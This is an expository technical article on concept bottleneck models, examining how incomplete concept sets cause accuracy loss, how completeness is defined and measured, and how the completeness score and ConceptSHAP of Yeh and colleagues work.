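# Concept completeness and the accuracy lost when annotated concepts are removed

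## Concept bottleneck models and the accuracy gap

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a fixed list of properties, called concepts, that people have named in advance, such as "curved beak" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from that list alone. Researchers build these networks because a person can read the list, compare it with the picture and correct it, whereas an ordinary image classifier outputs only a label. The design may reduce accuracy, because any relevant information in the picture that the list doesn't cover should be lost, and a network free to use the whole picture should make fewer mistakes. A set of concepts is complete when it carries all the information about the label that the input carries, so the size of the accuracy loss should depend on how complete the set is.

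In 2009, before concept bottleneck models had that name, researchers were already using named attributes to recognise faces and animals. Networks that went straight from image to label soon overtook these methods, which left the impression that readable concepts reduce accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revisited whether this was true of modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The field has grown quickly since then. In their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) counted two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

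### From image to concepts to label

Given a photograph of a crow, the first part of the model, the concept detector, turns the pixels into *k* numbers, one per concept. It gives a high number for "black wing", a low one for "red belly", and perhaps one in the middle for "curved beak" if the bird has turned its head away. The second part, the label predictor, turns those numbers into a species. For an image $x$, detector $g$ and label predictor $f$, the prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The image affects the prediction only through $g(x)$, the bottleneck.

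Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary image network to exactly *k* units, one per concept, and adding a training penalty that grows as each unit departs from the annotation for its concept. The training images therefore need concept annotations as well as labels, but new images need no annotation once the model is in use. For birds, they used Inception-v3, an existing image network, to detect the concepts and a single linear layer to predict the species, so each species' score is a weighted sum of concept values whose weights a reader can inspect.

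Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. *Independent* training fits the detector to the concept annotations and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true annotations. The label predictor never meets the detector's mistakes until the model is in use. *Sequential* training fits the detector in the same way but then fits the label predictor to the detector's own output, so that if the detector is unreliable on "curved beak", the label predictor can learn to give that concept less weight. *Joint* training fits both parts at once, by minimising over the training images

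$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error on the label $y_i$, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on concept $j$ against its annotation $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of a concept error relative to a label error. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept errors stop affecting training, and the result is an unconstrained network that learns to predict the label from the image with no concept layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 0.01 for birds. At that value, the 112 bird concepts together weigh about as much as the label, and the label error has some influence on the concept values.

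The concept detector can pass soft or hard values to the label predictor. A soft value is a degree of confidence, typically a probability such as 0.6 for "curved beak", while a hard value is 0 or 1. The sequential and joint bird models of 2020 are soft because they pass on the detector's raw scores, which convert directly into probabilities. In 2022 Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez described the hard alternative in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The label predictor trains on the true binary annotations, and in use, the model draws binary lists according to the detector's probabilities and averages its predictions over them. They noted that the most accurate bottleneck models were soft, and Knab and colleagues found continuous values in most of the work they reviewed. The choice matters for completeness because the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 can carry information about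 the picture that is lost if both values become 1.

Three more terms recur in this literature. An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one while the model is in use. For example, a person who can see the crow's black wing sets that value to 1, and the label predictor recomputes the species. *Leakage* is information about the label that the concept values carry in addition to the concepts they represent. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found it even where the detector had trained without any labels, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. A *side channel* is a deliberate path from image to label that bypasses the named concepts, which Koh and colleagues suggested to cope with an incomplete set.

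### The bird photographs of CUB

Most experiments on these models use CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues released in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). They defined 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Each group is one question with several possible answers, such as belly colour, which has 15, and they paid crowdworkers to answer the questions for every photograph. The usual split, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), is 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing.

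Koh and colleagues judged these annotations too noisy to use directly. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds had annotated each photograph, and one worker might call a belly red while another called it rufous. So they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as showing black wings, they gave every crow photograph that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts, still in 28 groups. Nearly all later work on CUB starts from this processed list.

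The vote replaces the original per-image labels with class-level labels, one concept list per species. A crow photographed head-on, with its wings out of sight, has the same list as a crow in flight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% for the annotations in which the crowdworkers had most confidence, so careless guessing cannot be the main cause of the disagreements. Some arise because parts of the bird are hidden in the picture. Others arise because the vote removes real variation within a species, such as differences between the sexes, or because crowdworkers marked features of parts that the photograph does not show. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker had marked a concept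 as present that is marked absent on the species list.

No two species in CUB share the same list of class-level labels, so the full list of 112 values identifies the species. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat CUB as a complete concept set for this reason in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, and a linear classifier they trained on the true class-level lists reached 100% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues point out that, conversely, a network that recognises the species by any means can fill in the whole list correctly without looking at a beak or a wing. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found the concepts in the picture.

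### What the first experiments found

The accuracy gap is the unconstrained network's task accuracy minus the bottleneck model's. Koh and colleagues measured it on CUB and on grading arthritis severity from knee X-rays. The X-ray models predict the grade as a number between 0 and 3, so they are compared by root mean square error, in units of one grade.

| Model | Error on CUB | Accuracy gap on CUB | Error on knee X-rays |
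|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 6.5 points | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 6.8 points | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 2.4 points | 0.418 |
| Unconstrained network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |
| Unconstrained, without the narrow layer | 17.3% | – | 0.443 |
| Unconstrained, with concepts as an extra training task | 16.2% | – | 0.425 |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as comparable to standard ones. This is fair for the X-rays, and even understates how well the bottleneck models do. For the birds, it fits the joint model better than the other two, since the independent model makes over a third more mistakes than the standard model.

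The last two rows are controls that help locate the source of the accuracy loss. The unconstrained network in the fourth row has a layer of *k* units like the bottleneck models, but those units are not trained to match the concepts. Removing that layer barely changed accuracy, so passing the image through 112 numbers is harmless in itself. The loss on CUB comes from requiring those numbers to represent concepts such as "black wing" and "curved beak". The network in the final row was trained to predict the concepts but did not have to classify images through them, and it was the most accurate of all on CUB. The size of the gap depends on the baseline, and measured against this network it widens to 3.7 points for the joint model and 7.8 for the independent one.

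On knee X-rays, by contrast, the sequential and joint bottleneck models outperformed the unconstrained network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. The 36,369 X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Radiologists had assessed each X-ray individually for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

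Koh and colleagues sketch an explanation in a much simpler setting. Suppose that $k$ concepts are noisy linear functions of $d$ input numbers, and that the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Fit an independent bottleneck model and a direct model by linear regression. As the training set grows, the bottleneck model's excess error, divided by the direct model's, is at most

$$\frac{1 + r\,k/d}{1 + r},$$

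where $r$ is the variance of the label's noise divided by that of the concepts' noise. With ten concepts, a hundred input numbers and $r = 10$, the bound is about 0.18. A bottleneck helps, then, when the concepts are few and less noisy than the label. But in this setting the input influences the label only through the concepts. The concept set is complete by assumption, and the formula offers no guidance for a set that is not.

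Most of the error in predicting knee grades from the ten concepts comes from reading the concepts off the X-ray, and rather little from what the list leaves out. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave a label predictor the radiologists' own concept values in place of the detector's estimates. Its error was 0.16, against 0.42 to 0.44 for full bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues' interventions support this, since correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The ten concepts are a favourable case for completeness because radiologists consult these same features when they assign the grade.

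The X-ray data originally came with 18 clinical features, according to the appendix of the 2020 paper. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. Keeping them had made the grade predictions worse, probably because the detector had too few positive examples to learn the rare features. All 18 features together carry at least as much information about the label as the remaining ten, so a concept set that was at least as complete had produced a less accurate model.

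The accuracy gap also depends on the test data. Koh and colleagues pasted the CUB birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of place during training and a different kind at test time. The unconstrained network had an error of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models. The bottleneck models therefore led by more than 14 points, after trailing by a few points on the original images with the same concepts and species.

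### When the list is too short

In 2026 experiments on CUB, Marcou and colleagues found little accuracy gap with the full list of 112 concepts but a large one with a shorter list. With all 112 concepts, a hard bottleneck model reached 69.6% accuracy and an unconstrained network 68.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both numbers are well below those of 2020, so only comparisons within one set of experiments are informative. When the researchers cut the list to 22 concepts, the hard bottleneck model reached 47.9%, compared with 64.8% for the unconstrained network.

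Incomplete concept lists are probably normal outside benchmarks. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that they are typical of real datasets because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. For example, a model that classifies animals will struggle with reptiles if its list omits "scales". There is little dispute that missing concepts reduce accuracy. Havasi and colleagues state that a hard bottleneck model with insufficient concepts will do worse than an unconstrained network, and Knab and colleagues write that performance "necessarily degrades", but neither statement quantifies the loss.

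How much accuracy should a concept bottleneck model lose if its concept set is incomplete, and can anyone know this before training it? An estimate would help anyone choosing concepts, especially before they have paid for annotations and training. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for usually judging a concept set only after training a model on it, and argue for assessing it beforehand.

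## What it means for a set of concepts to be complete

To assess a concept set before training a model on it, researchers need a definition of completeness that doesn't refer to any particular model. The usual one comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the label, $H(Y)$, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has seen the input: 1 bit for a fair coin toss, about 7.6 bits for 200 equally common bird species. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the concept values. A concept set is complete when

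$$I(Y;X\mid C) \;=\; H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X,C) \;=\; 0.$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the input, $C$ is the list of concept values, and the vertical bar means "given". $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the equation holds, a person who has read the concept list for a photograph learns nothing more about the species by looking at the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga requires only that this mutual information be close to zero, which is more realistic for photographs.

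When the concept values depend on the input alone, $I(Y;X\mid C)$ equals $I(Y;X) - I(Y;C)$, so the set is complete exactly when it carries as much information about the label as the input does. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) applies the same condition to any internal representation of an input and calls it sufficiency.

### Noisy labels, and a version in terms of accuracy

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete whenever $H(Y\mid C) > 0$, meaning that knowing the concepts still leaves some uncertainty about the label. Their definition of completeness agrees with the condition $I(Y;X\mid C)=0$ if the input determines the label, but it is stricter when labels are noisy. If annotators enter a yes-or-no label wrongly, at random, for one image in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty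 remain however good the concepts are, so no concept set drawn from the image could be complete under the stricter definition. An unconstrained network can't predict these random errors either, so they give it no advantage over a bottleneck model. The condition $I(Y;X\mid C)=0$ is therefore better suited to questions about the accuracy gap.

CUB satisfies both conditions because each species has its own class-level list of concepts. Given that list, the photograph provides no further information about the species. This holds even if the photograph shows only the back of the bird's head.

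Completeness also has a version in terms of accuracy. The best possible predictor, known as the Bayes classifier, always chooses the label that is most probable given what it has to go on. A concept set is complete in this sense when the best predictor from the concepts is right as often as the best predictor from the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid C)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid X)\Big].$$

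The inner term is the probability of the most likely label, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over all cases. If the concepts depend only on the input, a set that is complete in bits is also complete in accuracy, because the probabilities on the two sides are then the same.

Discarding a feature can lose information about the class without reducing accuracy. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, give an example with one binary feature and two classes. The rarer class has probability zero when the feature is absent and one third when it is present. The best guess is the more common class either way, so discarding the feature doesn't reduce accuracy, but it loses about 0.19 bits of information if the feature is present half the time. If the rarer class is a disease, a doctor would want to know whether a patient's risk is zero or one in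 three. Peña and Nilsson therefore advise practitioners to decide first whether they need only a predicted class or also a measure of confidence in it.

### Four distinctions

In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) define completeness for trained networks. They call a set of concepts complete if the concept scores are enough to recover the network's prediction, and they express the degree of completeness as a normalised accuracy. They add that the same measure can apply to the dataset's labels, with no network involved.

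A set of concepts can be complete for the true label but not for the network's output, or the reverse. Suppose an image network identifies one crow photograph correctly and mistakes another for a raven. Both photographs have the same class-level list of concepts, which is enough to determine the species but not which output the network gave for each photograph. Conversely, a list of backgrounds such as "open water" might fully account for the output of a network that classifies birds by their surroundings, yet be a poor guide to the species. The accuracy gap concerns the true label, so completeness for the label is the relevant kind here.

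Completeness is usually defined for the true annotations, but a bottleneck model in use has only its detector's estimates. With the shortened CUB list of 22 concepts, Marcou and colleagues found that a linear classifier reached 84.9% accuracy from the true values, while the hard bottleneck model reached 47.9% from predicted values. The linear classifier also beat the unconstrained network by 20 percentage points, which is possible because class-level annotations include facts about the bird that the photograph may not show.

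They also cut down AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 concepts to 9. Accuracy was 76.2% with the true concepts, 68.2% with the predicted ones and 92.5% for the unconstrained network. Even with perfect detection of the 9 concepts, a linear label predictor would therefore be 16 points less accurate than the unconstrained network. On CUB, by contrast, the larger loss comes from replacing the true concept values with predicted ones.

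Predicted values can also carry more information about the label than the true ones, through leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures this for each concept by taking the information that the predicted value carries about the label, subtracting what the true value carries, and dividing by the label's entropy. A set of true annotations may therefore be incomplete while the predicted values the label predictor receives are much less so.

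A concept can be useful even if the set it belongs to is inadequate. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes informative concepts from redundant and necessary ones. "Stripes" is informative for telling animals apart, "dark colour" is redundant once "black" is on the list, and "scales" is necessary for reptiles. Adding more informative concepts doesn't make up for a missing necessary one.

TCAV scores a concept by how often a small push towards it inside the network raises the score of a given class. Yeh and colleagues objected that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain the predictions. This could happen if researchers find several concepts mildly related to the prediction but miss the main one (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*).

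A set of concepts can be complete in principle but hard to use in practice, because mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to work out the label from the concepts. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but don't help a reader who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes counting only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract, which equals ordinary mutual information when the family is unrestricted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

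Whether a set of concepts is complete can depend on the form of the label predictor, which in bottleneck models is often linear. Suppose that a bird belongs to a species when it has either a black wing or a red belly but not both. The two concepts determine the label, but a weighted sum with a cut-off can get at most three of the four combinations right. Parisini and colleagues allow for this by training the label predictor separately on the true concepts and treating its accuracy as the most that a predictor of that form can reach. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) assume that the correct rule is linear and represent each concept as a direction in the input space. They measure what the concepts miss by the size of the part of the rule that lies outside those directions. This size is zero if the concepts are complete for a linear predictor.

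### A label decided by majority

A small example shows how accuracy and information change as concepts are removed. Suppose that a bird counts as "red" if at least two of three parts (crown, wing and belly) are red, and that each part is red in half of all birds, independently of the other two. Four of the eight equally likely combinations give a red bird, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty before any concept is known. Knowing all three concepts removes that uncertainty, and a linear predictor can determine the label from them because it only has to count the red parts.

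If the belly is removed, the crown and wing still determine the label in the half of all birds where they agree. In the other half they disagree, so the label depends on the belly, and the best predictor is right only half the time. Its overall accuracy is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$. The remaining uncertainty about the label is zero in the first half and 1 bit in the second, which averages 0.5 bits, so the two concepts keep 0.5 bits of the label's original 1 bit.

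If the wing is removed as well, only the crown is left. When the crown is red, the bird is red unless both missing parts are not, which happens one time in four. The same reasoning holds for a crown that isn't red, so the best predictor calls the bird red exactly when the crown is red, and it is right with probability 0.75. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a general formula for a single binary concept and a binary output, in which the best accuracy is one half plus half the average margin between the probabilities of the more likely and less likely outcomes. Here the margin is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ for either value of the crown, so the formula also gives $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.81 bits, and the crown alone provides about 0.19 bits of information about whether the bird is red.

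| Concepts left | Best accuracy | Information kept (bits) | Uncertainty remaining (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The second removal doesn't reduce accuracy, but it loses 0.31 bits of information. The final removal loses only 0.19 bits, even though it reduces accuracy by a quarter.

The two cases differ in how the uncertainty is spread. With two concepts, the predictor is certain about half of the birds and does no better than chance on the rest. With one concept, it is 75% confident about every bird. The average confidence is the same, but two concepts are much more useful when doubtful cases can be referred to an expert, because the predictor can then answer half of the cases without error. With one concept, every case is equally uncertain, so referring some of them would not make the remaining answers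 more reliable.

Hellman and Raviv (1970) proved in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the best predictor's error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. With two concepts, the error rate equals the bound of 0.25. With one, the error rate is also 0.25, but the bound is about 0.41. The number of bits a concept set has lost therefore limits the best predictor's error rate but doesn't determine it.

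Statisticians who select features for classifiers have known for decades about mismatches between accuracy and information. Ben-Bassat (1980), in *On the sensitivity of the probability of error rule for feature selection*, showed that, under certain conditions, the error rate can be the same for features that differ considerably in how well they separate the classes. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2014) notes that accuracy and information can even rank two features in opposite orders.

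Suppose a label is a fair coin toss. One concept matches the label 80% of the time. A second is hidden in half of the photographs and reveals the label with certainty in the rest. The second concept carries more information (0.5 bits against 0.28) but gives lower accuracy (75% against 80%). A researcher choosing between them would have to decide whether information or accuracy matters more. The accuracy gap measures only accuracy, so a concept set could lose many bits of information without widening it.

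### Parity, duplicates and the order of removal

If the rule for the same three concepts is parity (XOR) instead of majority, a bird is "odd" when an odd number of its parts are red. Knowing the colors of the crown and wing doesn't help predict the label, because it still depends on whether the belly is red. Removing one concept lowers the best possible accuracy from 1 to 0.5, where it stays after further removals, and reduces the information kept about the label from 1 bit to 0. Yeh and colleagues use a version of parity that works for any number of concepts to show why individual importance scores are not enough. With 112 concepts in such a rule, predictions from the 111 left after one removal would be no better than guessing.

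Duplicate concepts have the opposite effect. Suppose the label is whether the bird is red all over, and the three concepts are "red crown", "red wing" and "red belly" in a population where the parts always match. Removing the first two concepts does not reduce accuracy or information, but removing the third lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5 and information from 1 bit to 0. Exact copies are rare in real lists, but partial ones are common. Marcou and colleagues mention breast colour and underparts colour in CUB, which describe overlapping regions of the same bird. *ReCBM* (2026) uses such overlaps to search for a short list of concepts from which a model can reconstruct the others. A list counts as sufficient only if label accuracy and the concept score are both at least as high as the full model's.

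Information theorists call these two patterns synergy and redundancy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses two-input parity as its standard example of synergy, because each input alone carries 0 bits about the output and the pair carries 1. The majority rule is also partly synergistic. Each of its three parts alone carries about 0.19 bits, which adds up to 0.57, but together they carry the full bit. Adding up scores for single concepts would therefore understate how complete the set is. With duplicates, the sum would be too high, at 3 bits for a label that has only 1.

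Real concept lists probably contain both patterns, and a single summary number can hide them. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) criticises an older measure, interaction information, for mixing redundancy with synergy, which can make its value negative. The paper proposes a way to separate the two.

The order of removal matters as well. Suppose there are three concepts: "red crown", an exact copy of it under another name, and an independent concept, "red wing". The label is whether exactly one of crown and wing is red. A researcher who removes the copy first still has a complete set, with a best accuracy of 1. A researcher who removes "red wing" first is left with two copies of "red crown", and the best accuracy falls to 0.5. Scoring the concepts singly wouldn't have helped, because each carries 0 bits of information about the label by itself.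 *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) discusses a similar case, in which a feature is informative about the class only in combination with one particular other feature.

On a removal curve, the accuracy of the best possible predictor never rises as concepts are removed, because that predictor could already ignore any concept. A trained model's accuracy can rise, as it did with the knee X-rays, because the model has to learn from limited data which concepts to ignore. Peña and Nilsson proved that the rule for the best predictor is the only restriction on how subsets of concepts can rank. For any strict ranking by error rate that places each set ahead of the smaller sets inside it, some distribution of features and labels produces that ranking. There could be a task where one particular pair of concepts gives fewer errors than any set that lacks a member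 of the pair, including sets of 111. No shortcut is therefore guaranteed to find the best set of a given size, and in the worst case a researcher has to try every set of that size.

They also proved a more encouraging result about a different problem, finding the smallest set that is as accurate as the full list. A researcher can test each concept once, by removing only that concept from the full list, and then discard all those whose removal did not lower accuracy. But the proof assumes that every combination of concept values can occur and that the best predictor never produces a tie. Duplicate concepts violate the first assumption, and the procedure would discard both copies because removing either one alone does not lower accuracy. CUB is also far from meeting this assumption, because 112 yes-or-no concepts allow about $5\times10^{33}$ combinations and the class-level lists contain only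 200.

Completeness depends on how the concepts overlap, how they combine to determine the label, and which are removed first, so neither the number of concepts nor the fraction kept measures it. A set of two concepts can be complete while a set of 111 is useless. Marcou and colleagues kept seven of CUB's 28 concept groups, one of 1,184,040 possible choices. The 84.9% accuracy they got from true concepts applies only to that choice, and another seven groups could give a different result.

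## The completeness score and how it is computed

For real photographs, nobody can calculate the best accuracy obtainable from a list of concepts, because that would require knowing the probability of every label for every combination of concept values. Researchers instead estimate it by training a predictor on the concepts. Yeh and colleagues built a widely used score on this idea, in a 2019 preprint published at NeurIPS in 2020. They wanted to explain trained networks, and their concepts were directions inside the network that an algorithm had found without annotations. Using the score to estimate how much accuracy a concept bottleneck model will lose therefore requires some care.

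### From a layer to a score

A trained classifier $f$ can be split at one of its inner layers. The part before the split, $\phi$, turns an input into activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. The part after it, $h$, turns activations into a label, so $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. Image networks have separate activations for overlapping patches of the picture. At the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patches, each 164 pixels square, with 512 activations per patch. A concept is a direction in the 512-dimensional space of a patch's activations, written as a vector $c_j$ of length 1.

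For each patch, Yeh and colleagues compute the inner product of the activations with every concept direction. They scale the activations to length 1, like the concept directions, so the result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then set every value below a threshold $\beta$ to zero. They do this because a low value means only that the patch is not close to the concept, so differences between low values have no meaning. Finally, they scale each patch's list of values to length 1 for numerical stability.

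Suppose there are two concepts and $\beta = 0.2$. For a patch with values (0.6, 0.1), the threshold gives (0.6, 0) and the scaling then gives (1, 0). A patch with (0.6, 0.3) becomes about (0.89, 0.45). A patch with (0.25, 0.1) also becomes (1, 0), so the scaling removes the difference between a strong and a weak match whenever only one concept passes the threshold.

The lists for all patches together make up the concept score $v(x)$, which contains $m \times T$ numbers for $m$ concepts and $T$ patches. A small additional network, $g$, turns these numbers back into a full set of activations for the layer, and $h$ turns those into a label. Training changes only $g$, while $h$ stays frozen. The completeness score is

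$$\eta \;=\; \frac{\sup_g P\big[h(g(v(x))) = y\big] - a_r}{P\big[f(x) = y\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ is the best result over all choices of $g$. The completeness score is 0 if predictions from the concept scores can do no better than chance, and 1 if they can match the original network's accuracy.

For example, suppose a network recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy and the best $g$ reaches 81%. Chance is 2%, so the score is $(0.81-0.02)/(0.90-0.02) \approx 0.90$. With the same accuracies but only two classes, chance is 50% and the score falls to $0.31/0.40 \approx 0.78$. The rescaling is useful because 81% is a much weaker result on two classes than on fifty.

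Yeh and colleagues keep $h$ instead of training a new classifier to map concept scores directly to labels. They give two reasons. The completeness score then depends on the architecture and parameters of the network it is meant to explain, and calculating it requires much less computation because only $g$ has to be trained.

Their formula differs slightly from their prose, which says that a complete set allows someone to recover the network's predictions, because the formula counts correct labels. Suppose the network and the best $g$ are each right on 90% of the images but make their mistakes on different ones. The score is 1, although the two disagree on up to a fifth of the images. The score can exceed 1 if $g$ corrects some of the network's mistakes. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring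 the distance between the recovered outputs and the network's own outputs, without using correct labels.

### Parity, and the share of each concept

Yeh and colleagues motivate the score with the parity rule, under which all $m$ concepts together score 1 and any $m-1$ of them score 0. TCAV measures only first-order effects on the output, so it might miss all of the concepts.

A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called this example pathological, since a subset of concepts usually provides some of the information. The reviewer said that a useful score should reflect this and that the completeness score does. Under the majority rule from the previous section, for example, the score is 1 with all three concepts, 0.5 with two or one, and 0 with none.

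To divide the score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. They call the result ConceptSHAP. The share of concept $c_i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts is

$$s_i \;=\; \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

This is the same as adding the concepts one at a time, recording how much adding $c_i$ raises the score, and averaging over all possible orders. It is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the full score, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each score.

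In the parity example with three concepts, only the last concept added raises the score. Each concept comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a ConceptSHAP value of 1/3. Each also gets 1/3 under the majority rule, because the three concepts are interchangeable. But removing one concept reduces the score to zero under parity and by half under majority, so a concept's ConceptSHAP value does not determine how much the score falls when that concept is removed.

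Duplicates make the difference larger. In the earlier example with "red crown", its exact copy and "red wing", "red wing" gets 2/3 and the two copies get 1/6 each, although the label depends equally on crown and wing. Removing either copy alone does not reduce accuracy.

Calculating the shares exactly requires the score of every subset of concepts, and 53 concepts have about $9 \times 10^{15}$ subsets. Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression instead. On the AwA animal photographs, finding the concepts and computing their shares took about three hours on one graphics card.

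They also tried the method on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a network classified as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four discovered concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The concepts' listed shares of this score are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90. Under the first of the four conditions, they should add up to 0.97. They perhaps fall short because the shares are estimates.

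To check that the concepts affect the network, Yeh and colleagues appended five typical phrases for one concept to every test review. Phrases for the first concept, such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases for the second lowered it only to 0.364. The conference version added a control, where five random sentences left the average at 0.498. The second concept has the larger share despite its weaker effect, so a concept's share does not measure how strongly it affects the score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first may not explain.

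### An experiment with known shapes

For the main test of the method, Yeh and colleagues drew their own images, so they knew the right answer in advance. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, such as a cross, each present with probability one half and in a random colour and position. Every image also had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was positive if shape 2, 3 or 4 was present, another if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present, and another if shape 3 was present. A network with five convolutional layers, trained on 48,000 images, reached 0.999 accuracy on 12,000 others.

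The five shapes are a complete set by construction, and the experiment tested whether an algorithm that searches for directions with a high completeness score would find them. Yeh and colleagues compared their method with k-means clustering, PCA (which picks the directions along which the activations vary most), and two versions of ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images. Each method produced five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Eight students judged each method.

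| Method | Shapes found, out of 5 | Automatic match with the true shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE, with patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.8 | – |

All eight students who saw the new method's concepts named all five shapes. Other methods often failed because they returned the same shape twice or mixed two shapes in one concept. This is good evidence that the search works on this task, but weaker evidence for the completeness score itself, because the search also rewarded concepts for having similar closest patches and for differing from one another. Without the completeness term, the concepts scored much lower on completeness, but the students did not see that version.

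The score's zero point is also a problem, because the published label rules make many of the labels lopsided. For example, the label that needs shape 2, 3 or 4 is positive in seven images out of eight. Always guessing the more common answer for each label, without looking at any image, is right about 64% of the time on average. If "random guessing" means a coin toss, with $a_r = 0.5$, an empty set of concepts therefore scores about 0.28. The score starts at 0 only if $a_r$ is the accuracy of the best constant guess.

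### The score for a single yes-or-no concept

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* shows what the score measures in the simplest case. Let the concept $c(x)$ and the network's output $f(x)$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the target be the network's own output and not the correct label. The paper makes this change because, for example, whether a borrower eventually repaid has no bearing on how a network used the borrower's profession. The best accuracy in the numerator then follows the single-concept formula from the previous section:

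$$S \;=\; \frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \; P(c(x) = \ell).$$

The proof uses the fact that the concept has only two values, so $g$ can produce only two sets of activations, and $h$ turns each of them into one answer. Choosing the best $g$ therefore means choosing an answer for each value of the concept, and the best answer is the output the network gives more often for that value. The expectation inside the bars is the margin between the two outputs.

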